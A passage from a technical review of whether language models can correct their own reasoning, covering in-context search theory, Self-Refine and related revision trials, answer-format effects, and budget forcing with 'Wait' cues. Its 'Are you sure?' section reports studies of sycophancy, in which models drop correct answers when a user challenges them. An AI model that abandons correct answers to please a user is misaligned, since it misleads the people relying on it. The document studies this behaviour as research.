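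Selection is stronger when a test mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose one question has a pass rate of 90% and another 10%. The overall pass rate is 50%, but nine out of ten failures come from the hard question. If the program discards each failed trace and starts again, the new attempts succeed only 18% of the time, even though the prefix contains no earlier mistake.

All this assumes that the continuation is sampled as the original was, with the same model, prompt, temperature and remaining token allowance. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* subtracted the length of each prefix from the 32,000-token limit, so a continuation had no more room than the original trace. Adding "Wait", forcing an immediate answer or granting extra tokens breaks this assumption, and accuracy can then rise or fall. In budget forcing, for example, $V$ is zero at the end of a failed trace, because the trace is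 finished and the answer is wrong. Blocking the stop begins a different process, whose success rate is the repair rate $r$.

### Learning from failures within one context

Neither calculation explains what would produce a good repair rate. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, propose that it comes from finding the first mistake and avoiding it in later attempts. They ask how many attempts a model needs when it makes them one after another in a single context and can still see the failed ones. Each attempt has at most $n$ reasoning steps, and each step has at most $W$ alternatives.

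The model's ordinary probabilities act as a prior, a first guess about which steps lead to a solution. If each step is correct with probability 0.7, a 40-step solution is correct about once in 1.6 million independent attempts, and the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wolf and colleagues also require that the model have at least a small probability $\gamma$ of taking a correct next step from any correct prefix, because otherwise no amount of searching would help.

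After each failed attempt, the model reflects and marks one step as invalid. It only needs to identify the earliest wrong step with some probability $p_r$, once the same wrong beginning has appeared in $m_r$ failed attempts. When it misses that step, it marks a later one.

Each mark then makes the marked step less likely. For a step $s$ after a prefix $h$, the new logit is

$$\ell(s\mid h,\text{history})=\ell_0(s\mid h)-\eta\,n(h,s)$$

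where $\ell_0$ is the original logit, $n(h,s)$ is the number of marks against that step, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the model responds. One mark multiplies the odds of the step by $e^{-\eta}$. Suppose the model writes 7 × 12 = 74 with probability 0.9 and the correct product otherwise. With $\eta=0.5$, ten marks reduce the probability of the mistake to about 0.06.

A real model would have to learn something like this subtraction from training. Wolf and colleagues show that the rule is at least a sensible target. If a mark is right with probability $q$, independently each time, and carries no information about other steps, Bayes' rule gives exactly this update with $\eta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. So $\eta$ is zero when marks are right half the time, and it increases as they become more reliable.

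### Early and late error-finding

Finding the first mistake matters because rejecting a step also rejects everything that could follow from it. For example, a model that marks 7 × 12 = 74 as wrong avoids every solution that starts from 74, but a model that marks only the later subtraction as wrong can write 74 again and use it differently.

Proposition 4.1 gives a lower bound on the number of attempts needed before the first step improves. It assumes that reflection marks only steps in the second half of an attempt until it has marked all the wrong ones there, and that every wrong prefix in the first half has at least two continuations. A wrong first step then leads to at least $2^{n/2}$ different wrong steps in the second half of an $n$-step solution, and each failed attempt eliminates at most one. The model's chance of taking a correct first step therefore does not change until it has made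 that many attempts, which is about a million for a 40-step solution.

The result depends on the assumption that criticism of a late step leaves the probabilities of all earlier steps unchanged. Someone who got a wrong answer every time they calculated from 74 would begin to doubt the 74, and a capable model might similarly lower its probability. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a real model could compensate for late feedback with a smarter update.

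Proposition 4.2 covers the opposite kind of feedback, in which the model makes an approved step more likely. If the model approves a wrong step after a correct prefix, the chance of a correct solution falls, because the probability added to that step is taken from the alternatives. With two equally likely steps, one right and one wrong, a single mistaken approval at $\eta=0.5$ reduces the chance of the right one from 50% to 38%. The failed check in the pencil problem was a mistaken approval. The proposition covers only mistaken approvals, so it doesn't show that positive feedback does harm overall. Wolf and colleagues argue that rejection is safer, and prove that search remains efficient if reflection wrongly rejects each correct step only a limited number of times.

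When reflection does find the earliest mistake, the number of attempts needed grows far more slowly. Theorem 4.3 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the model finds a correct solution within

$$T=\tilde O\!\left(nWm_r+\frac{nW}{p_r\eta}\log\frac1\gamma+\frac{1}{p_r^2}\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

attempts, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The proof is mostly counting. Along a single correct path there are at most $nW$ places to make a first mistake. Each mistake needs a limited number of marks before the model practically stops making it, and a useful mark arrives with probability at least $p_r$ once the mistake has recurred often enough. For 40 steps with three alternatives each, there are at most 120 possible first mistakes. If each needed 20 marks and half the reflections hit the target, about 4,800 attempts would be enough, compared with the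 1.6 million independent ones above.

Even 4,800 attempts are far too many for one context window. At 800 tokens each, about 40 attempts would fill the 32,768-token window of s1-32B. The theorem compares rates of growth, so a polynomial number of attempts can still be too many to fit.

Small delays are also expensive. If reflection lands up to $\Delta$ steps after the first mistake, the main term in the bound grows by the factor

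$$1+W+W^2+\dots+W^{\Delta}$$

With three alternatives per step, that is 4 for a delay of one step, 13 for two, 364 for five and 88,573 for ten. The model has to rule out the whole subtree below the mistake before it attributes the error to the mistake itself. The result also assumes that the model makes this attribution once it has exhausted the later steps. Wolf and colleagues simulated the search on artificial trees, with the update rule built in. Growth was exponential with late marks but not with early ones, consistent with the proofs.

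### Measurements on reasoning models

To check for a similar pattern in practice, Wolf and colleagues sampled traces on AIME 2025 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They cut each trace about every 1,000 tokens, told the model to give a final answer, and estimated the pass rate from 100 completions. The pass rate generally climbed towards 1, with some reversals, in traces that ended correctly, but stayed low and fluctuated in those that failed. A 7-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

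This agrees with the theory, but a model that learned nothing from its mistakes could produce much the same pattern, because sorting traces by outcome makes pass rates rise in the successful ones and fall in the failed ones for any sampler. The pass rates also measure how often the model is right if it has to answer immediately, which is not strictly $V(t)$, since a model halfway through a sound calculation may not have an answer yet.

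Wolf and colleagues also measured how the pass rate changed from one "Wait" to the next. Most changes were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. The negative changes are more informative because the analysis used only successful traces, which favours gains. Even in traces that eventually reached a correct answer, some reconsiderations made one less likely.

In another test, the model answered, had its reasoning reopened with "Wait", reflected for 100 or 1,000 tokens, and answered again. Some pass rates rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while others fell or did not change. With 20 completions per estimate, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of more than 10%, so some of these increases may have started from a higher rate than the one measured. Still, the test shows that forcing a model to reconsider can sharply raise or lower its chance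 of answering correctly.

The theorem also assumes that the model never resumes from a prefix it has already rejected. Real models do. Wolf and colleagues counted how many failed AIME 2025 traces contained a reasoning loop, meaning that the model kept returning to such a prefix:

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 48% |
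| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

They call loops a major failure mode and say their theorem is about an idealised model that avoids loops. Larger models looped less, and random sampling helped at every size. The count covers only failed traces, so it doesn't show whether a loop caused the failure or began when the model was already stuck.

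## Trials in which a model is asked to revise its answer

In a revision trial, researchers grade a model's first answer, ask the model to revise it, and grade the second answer. The change in score is hard to interpret because the request to revise may add instructions that the first prompt left out, imply that the answer was wrong, or give the model another chance to write its answer in a readable form. The best-known trials date from 2023, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested.

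### Large gains in writing, almost none in arithmetic

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The table gives the scores before and after revision.

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Comparisons won | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
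| Replying in a dialogue | Comparisons won | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing acronyms | Comparisons won | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
| Writing with 20–30 set concepts | Concepts covered | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
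| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

In the first three rows, a judge compared the first draft with the rewritten one, and ties counted for neither. GPT-4, which was also the judge, gained 49 points in dialogue, meaning that its rewritten reply won about three comparisons in four. When the researchers compared 150 dialogue replies themselves, without knowing which version was which, they also preferred the rewritten one more often, by 48% to 20%, with no preference in the rest. An average over all seven tasks mixes preferences like these with solved problems.

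On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT did best with specific feedback, scoring 43.2, compared with 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it rewrote without any. Averaged over the three models, concept coverage rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three, so more than half of the improvement came in the first round. Madaan and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four fresh drafts, and human judges preferred the refined output to all four, so extra drafts alone don't explain the gains in writing.

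Arithmetic was different because the feedback rarely reported an error. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the solutions, although about 25% were wrong. Even if the other 6% were all wrong, the feedback would have missed about three-quarters of the errors. When the program used the answer key to send back only wrong answers for revision, scores rose by 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4.

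Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found a problem with one of the large gains. In the task of writing text that includes a given set of concepts, the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to use all of them, but the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with a later version of ChatGPT's model, coverage rose from 53.0% on the first call to 61.1% after seven calls. When they added an explicit instruction to the first prompt to include every concept, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revising it with the original Self-Refine prompts lowered coverage to 75.1%. Any trial of revision therefore needs a first prompt as complete as the feedback prompt. This result doesn't explain the gains in dialogue or sentiment, where Huang and colleagues ran no such test.

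### Reasoning with and without an answer key

In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model answered reasoning questions, reviewed each answer for problems, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. The last column shows the results when the program checked each answer against the key and stopped at the first correct one.

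| Model and test | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

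No model gained without the answer key. Some of the losses are small. Every model except GPT-3.5-Turbo answered only 200 questions per test, and GPT-4-Turbo's final loss on GSM8K was three questions. The wording of the request also explains part of the harm. GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompt instructed it to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. On CommonsenseQA, where several wrong options look plausible, the model often switched to one of them. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, it scored 91.0% on GSM8K after each of the two rounds, one question below its first score. None of the three wordings they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 produced a gain.

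On multiple-choice questions, random guessing with the answer key would score nearly as well as the self-correction in the last column. Suppose a program replaced each of GPT-3.5-Turbo's wrong answers on CommonsenseQA with a random choice from the four remaining options and, if that was also wrong, guessed again from the other three. It would fix about half the errors and reach about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table. A high score obtained with the answer key is therefore poor evidence that the model can judge its own work.

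Huang and colleagues also compared majority voting with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from an earlier version of GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 76.7% of the time. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. Debate starts from several answers, so this isn't a direct test of one model revising alone. In the single-model trials, GPT-3.5-Turbo was less accurate after five calls than on its first answer.

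### Finding the mistake and fixing it

A model may fail to correct an answer because it cannot find the mistake, or because it cannot fix a mistake it has found. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them, and marked the first wrong step in each, if any. The mistakes were unambiguous, and annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4 did best of the five models tested, but it correctly located the mistake, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 was right about its own solutions in at most 24.7% of cases.

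In the repair test, the program deleted the first wrong step, as labeled by humans, and everything after it. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step, with up to eight tries to produce a different one, and finished the solution. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected 5% to 22%, so knowing where the mistake was helped more than just trying again. Restarting from the labeled mistake also made 0% to 11% of the right answers wrong, but this range rests on few cases because 85% of the solutions for most tasks were chosen to have wrong answers.

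The paper's title claims slightly more than the experiment tested. In the pencil problem, this procedure would delete 7 × 12 = 74 and have the model continue from the text before it. The model never had to correct a mistake that was still in its context, as it must in Self-Refine or budget forcing. The improvement fits the explanation that Tyen and colleagues prefer, that models are bad at finding errors, but it fits anchoring equally well because the procedure also removed the text a model could anchor to.

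An analysis by Madaan and colleagues suggests that models have trouble choosing a fix as well as locating the error. They read 35 cases from arithmetic and code optimisation in which Self-Refine had failed. The feedback put the error in the wrong place in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6%.

### "Are you sure?"

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested how models respond to a challenge that contains no criticism. In their FlipFlop experiment, a model answered a classification question, a simulated user challenged the answer, and the model either confirmed or changed it. They ran 67,640 such conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five wordings of the challenge.

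After a plain "Are you sure?", the models changed 24.8% of their right answers and 36.4% of their wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 8.1 points. Averaged over all five wordings of the question, they changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Accuracy fell most, by 22.9 points, after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The models differed widely, with GPT-4 changing 10.4% of its right answers across the five wordings and Claude 1.3 changing 59.9%.

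The models changed wrong answers more often than right ones, so their changes weren't random, but the difference was too small for revision to improve accuracy. First answers were right about 69% of the time on average. At that accuracy, the share of wrong answers corrected must be about 2.2 times the share of right answers made wrong just to break even. Here the ratio would have been only 1.5 even if every changed wrong answer had become right.

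Laban and colleagues attribute the changes to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. On that reading, the model treats the question as a sign that the user disagrees, and its reply is little evidence of whether it rechecked the problem. A forced "Wait" in a reasoning trace doesn't come from a user, so these rates don't apply to budget forcing.

Later models vary at least as much. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged every answer in two separate ways.

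| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro corrected seven wrong answers and changed only two right answers to wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 corrected six and did the reverse 72 times. The GPT-5.2 result needs to be replicated, because it is strange for a mild question to do so much more harm than a flat contradiction. It also contrasts with *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), which challenged models over eight rounds and counted 28 cases in which GPT-5.2 gave up a right answer after simple questioning, against 109 for Claude 4.5. Whether a model keeps its answers seems to depend on the details of the conversation as well as on the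 model. In conversational question answering, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers, while neither challenging the model nor asking again corrected wrong ones.

### Gains that come from readable answers

All these scores depend on a program or person extracting a final answer from the model's text. If the text breaks off before the answer, or gives it in an unexpected form, an automatic grader usually marks it wrong. A revision that states the same answer properly then counts as a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent effect of revision arises in this way. They asked models to review their reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep the answer, and split the change in accuracy into three parts:

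$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\Delta_{\text{content}}+\Delta_{\text{recovered}}+\Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content effect is the share of questions that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong, among questions where the program could read both answers. The recovered part counts questions that went from an unreadable answer to a right one. The lost part, which is negative, counts questions that went from a right answer to an unreadable one. The three parts add up to the total change in accuracy.

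Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, gained 14.5 percentage points on 400 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, or 58 more right answers. Of these, 55 replaced unreadable answers, and the other three were the net gain from changed answers. The table shows this result and those for five of the other 28 combinations of model, test and prompt, in percentage points. TriviaQA consists of short factual questions, and ARC consists of school science questions.

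| Model and test | Total | Content | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0 | +10.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | +4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

The models with 4 billion parameters or more rarely changed a readable answer, except on TriviaQA and in programming. The two smallest models changed 7% to 20% of their readable answers in five of six tests, and lost accuracy by doing so. The 2-billion-parameter model appeared to gain 8 points on MMLU because of recovered answers, even though its revisions were harmful.

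Answer formatting problems can also make revision appear to lower scores. An earlier set of prompts showed the answer format as a placeholder in angle brackets, which models sometimes copied literally, and encouraged long revisions that ran out of tokens before the answer. With those prompts, revision seemed to lower the 2-billion-parameter model's score on the same MMLU questions by 5.3 points. This is a reason for some caution about the older negative results too. Huang and colleagues included format instructions in their prompts, but their counts of changed answers don't distinguish new wrong answers from unreadable ones.

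When an unreadable answer becomes a correct one, the model may also have changed its answer. To check, Chen and colleagues kept the reasoning from both rounds and made the model end each with a readable answer by blocking every token that couldn't be part of one. Where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total and the content effect. For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. So format explains most of the large gains. Some of what remains may be real correction, or the forced ending may itself have helped the model settle on an answer.

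In another check, the program appended "Therefore, my final answer is" to Qwen3.5-4B's unreadable GSM8K solutions. This produced the right answer for 63.5% of them, compared with 19.2% after two rounds of revision.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, gained between 8 and 27.5 points, with a content effect of exactly zero in all five tests. But between 22% and 49% of their first answers were unreadable, so those tests left out many of the questions on which the models might have made a real correction. The Qwen and Gemma models ran with their long reasoning mode switched off, and the results may not hold for reasoning models that use it.

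### Where revision has helped

Revision has helped most often when a draft can be checked against an explicit requirement. A missing concept is easier to spot than a wrong line of algebra, which can look correct. According to Chen and colleagues, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) similarly found that revision helped on some tasks with checkable constraints but failed on open reasoning.

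Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested how much models gain from knowing the requirements. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten items, and a response passed only if GPT-4.1, acting as grader, found that it met every one. The models could revise over five turns, counting the first answer, under different conditions:

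| Model and help with revision | First answer | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no help | 27.5% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5, told which items it had missed | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no help | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown the whole checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told which items it had missed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

These models revised their answers very well once they knew what to revise. When the feedback covered only half the checklist, models fixed the items it mentioned and mostly left the others alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hard part is identifying what needs fixing, much as Tyen and colleagues had argued two years earlier about weaker models. But the feedback came from the same checklist that decided the grade, so it was close to an answer key. The objection to Self-Refine's concept test also applies here, because the models wrote their first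 answers without the checklist and might have passed many more problems on the first attempt if they had seen it.

Reasoning models gained little more than others when they revised alone. DeepSeek-R1 went from 8.1% to 7.9%, and the length of its reasoning fell by 70% after the first turn. It did most of its checking while writing the first answer and mostly reaffirmed that answer in later turns. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* notes that asking such a model to revise tests the effect of another look after it has already deliberated. Claude Opus 4.1, however, improved by 7.8 points on law problems, and Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 could also improve its answers on AIME 2024.

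A weak first draft leaves more room for improvement, but the model has to be capable of writing a better one. Llama-2 had plenty of errors to correct on GSM8K, yet revision still lowered its accuracy by 25 points. In the concept test, by contrast, the vague prompt drew poor drafts from a model that could do much better. A stronger model editing a weaker model's draft has a similar advantage. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT criticise and rewrite arithmetic solutions by Vicuna-13B, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. Even with this outside help, accuracy stayed far below the 74.8% that ChatGPT scored on its own first attempts.

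These trials can measure whether revision improves answers, but the answers alone can't explain why it fails. Suppose a model miscalculates 7 × 12 as 74 in the pencil problem, answers 59, and repeats 59 after reviewing its work. It may have accepted 74 because the number was already in its context. It may also be prone to that error and make it again in a fresh attempt, or it may have ended its review without redoing the multiplication. All three explanations fit the same pair of answers. Distinguishing them requires giving the same model the same question with and without the mistake in its context.

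## Experiments that stop a model early or make it continue

Budget-forcing experiments often plot accuracy against reasoning length on a single curve that combines two interventions. At shorter lengths, a program may have cut the model off before it finished, and at longer lengths, it may have made the model continue after it tried to stop. Either intervention can make the curve rise. The curve can therefore seem to show that cutting a trace short lowers accuracy, that forcing it to continue raises accuracy, and that a cue such as "Wait" leads the model to correct its mistakes. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these claims than for others.

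### What s1 measured

Muennighoff and colleagues compared methods of controlling length on three measures. Take a set $\mathcal{A}$ of runs on one benchmark, each with a different amount of reasoning, and let $f(a)$ be the accuracy when the model writes $a$ tokens of reasoning. Control is the share of runs whose length stays within limits chosen in advance. The other two measures are

$$\text{Scaling}=\frac{1}{\binom{|\mathcal{A}|}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a},\qquad \text{Performance}=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} f(a)$$

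Scaling is the average slope between pairs of runs, and performance is the best accuracy in any run.

On AIME 2024, budget forcing had 100% control, a scaling score of 15 and a performance of 56.7%. Telling the model how many tokens it could use gave 40% control, a scaling score of −24 and a performance of 40.0%, because the model couldn't count its tokens reliably even after being trained to. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote longer steps. *Budget Internalization* had a similar result with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and much smaller model, which wrote 23,400 tokens on average when the prompt gave it 4,000 and 27,300 when the prompt gave no figure. Enforcing the length with a program is therefore a better way to control it in experiments than asking the model to comply.

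The scaling score doesn't show where on the curve a gain occurs. Suppose a model normally stops after 2,000 tokens. Its accuracy is 20% if a program cuts it off at 1,000 tokens, 40% at 2,000, and still 40% if the program makes it continue to 4,000. The slopes between the three pairs of token counts are 20, 0 and 6.7 percentage points per thousand tokens, and the score is their average, 8.9. The score is positive even though making the model continue didn't improve its accuracy.

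The best-known result for s1-32B comes from making the model continue reasoning. Without budget forcing, it solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems (50.0%). It solved 16 with two forced continuations and 17 (56.7%) at its best. Accuracy leveled off at six continuations.

Scores on the other two benchmarks also rose, from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, but part of the increase came from stopping the model early. A limit of about 30,000 tokens, which made the model give its best guess when it was stuck in a loop, raised the scores to 93.0% and 57.6% without any added "Wait". That leaves no gain on MATH-500 to attribute to the forced continuations, and a gain of four questions on GPQA Diamond.

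Muennighoff and colleagues also blocked the model's attempt to stop twice and varied the text that they added each time:

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forced continuation | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

They concluded that "Wait" generally works best, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem. They calculated a 95% confidence interval of −13 to +20 percentage points for another one-problem difference on this test, between two sets of training data. The differences between adding a word and adding nothing are larger. When the model had to continue with nothing added, it answered 14 fewer questions correctly on MATH-500 and five fewer on GPQA than when it was allowed to stop. The table is therefore some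 evidence that a model needs a prompt of some kind when it has to continue, but hardly any evidence about which word is best.

### Cutting a trace short

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examined s1's method by separating the effect of stopping a model early from the effect of making it continue. For each of four models, Wu set the highest limit at a length that the model exceeded on fewer than 10% of AIME 2024 problems, then repeatedly lowered the limit by roughly half. A model that reached the limit had to answer without further reasoning. Two of the models, s1-32B and DeepSeek-V3, had been trained on long reasoning traces, while the other two, Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, had not.

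Accuracy fell in all four models as the limit came down, because problems need solutions of different lengths and each lower limit interrupts a few more of them. Each plot therefore shows accuracy rising with length, including the plot for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model from which Muennighoff and colleagues made s1-32B. Wu concludes that the length limit produces most of the familiar curve, and that the curve doesn't require training on reasoning traces.

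The models differed in how much their reasoning could be cut before they lost correct answers. The two Qwen models began to lose them when the limit was about 100 tokens below what a problem had needed. s1-32B could still answer many problems correctly with a third of its original trace, because it often reached the answer early and then checked it or solved the problem another way.

The size of the loss also depends on what the program does at the limit. If it stops the model, an unfinished response has no answer and counts as wrong. *Budget Internalization* compared this with forcing an answer from the unfinished reasoning, at the same total number of tokens. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with hidden tests.

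| Qwen3.5-4B, limit of about 4,000–5,000 tokens | Stopped at the limit | Answer forced at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3% | 19.8% |

With ample room to reason, the model scored about 79% on GPQA. Stopping it at roughly 4,100 tokens lowered the score by 74 percentage points. About 55 of those points were lost because the model had no chance to answer, and only about 19 because the answers it could give by then were less accurate. On AIME, the forced answers were still mostly wrong, so the model did need the missing reasoning there.

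A longer trace is not necessarily more likely to be right. Muennighoff and colleagues had s1-32B answer AIME problems repeatedly until every trace was shorter than a given limit, which took an average of 655 tries per problem for a limit of 3,500 tokens. Accuracy fell as the limit rose, the opposite of the trend under budget forcing. They attribute this to short traces tending to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones include more mistakes and backtracking. In one problem they inspected, the shorter trace went straight to the right approach, while the longer one backtracked a lot and got the answer wrong.

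Discarding long traces selects the attempts that went well, while cutting a trace short interrupts an attempt regardless of how it was going. So even if short traces are more accurate, that is no reason to cut long ones. A drop in accuracy from cutting traces is also no reason to expect gains from making a model continue past the point where it would have stopped.

### Forcing a trace past its stopping point

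Wu tested that last step separately by adding "Wait" to completed responses. With greedy decoding, s1-32B's score stayed fairly steady over the first few cues, but the set of problems it solved changed. For example, it solved one problem but not another after one "Wait", and the reverse after two. The score rose at the fourth cue and fell at the fifth. In a simpler example, a model said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after another, so someone without the answer key wouldn't know which round to keep.

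The other four models each got two cues. The results below are averages over three runs of AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.7 (two runs for DeepSeek-V3, after one produced nonsense).

| Model | First answer | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers unchanged by the first cue | Identical replies to both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% | 12.0% |
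| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 1.1% |
| r1-distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% | 55.6% |

Three models improved slightly. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained the most, with three more correct answers in 90 attempts after two cues. It changed 27 answers at the first cue, for a net gain of one correct answer.

The last row is the most informative, because r1-distill-Qwen-32B is a real reasoning model and had many right answers it could have lost. It was right in 70 of 90 attempts. The first "Wait" changed only one answer and left the score the same, so that change must have been from one wrong answer to another. The model corrected none of its 20 wrong answers. The sample is small, and a true correction rate of 10% would still give no corrections in 20 tries about one time in eight. Still, the model almost always repeated its answer, even when it was wrong.

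Wu's procedure may have encouraged this. Wu added the cue after a finished response and sent the whole conversation back to the model, which is closer to Self-Refine than to the original method. Wu also tried a temperature of about 2 to break up the repetition. The replies varied more in wording, but r1-distill-Qwen-32B still kept 96.7% of its answers after the first cue. At that temperature, DeepSeek-V3's first answers fell to 20% and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's to zero.

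Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, extended traces much further and used larger tests. They took three reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and repeatedly added "Wait" inside the trace on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Accuracy rose at first and then fell for every combination of model and test. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% with its normal traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Its score rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% by 15,980. The test has 1,320 questions, so both the rise and the fall are far too large to be due to chance. When the researchers instead forced every trace to an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, accuracy again declined at the higher settings.

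This is the best evidence that forced continuation can both help and do serious harm. To raise accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3%, the model must have repaired at least 29% of its wrong answers, even if it spoiled no right ones. Ghosal and colleagues didn't separate corrected answers from newly readable ones, so part of the gain may come from formatting. When accuracy fell, the model spoiled more answers than it repaired.

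### Is the early gain an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues don't regard the early rise as better reasoning. They propose that longer traces make the model's answers more varied, and that more variety first raises and then lowers the chance of hitting the right one. Their illustration puts answers on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_\pi^2$, and the reward is another bell curve with variance $\sigma_r^2$. If $d$ is the distance between the two centres and $v=\sigma_\pi^2+\sigma_r^2$, the expected reward is

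$$E[r]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\,e^{-d^2/(2v)}$$

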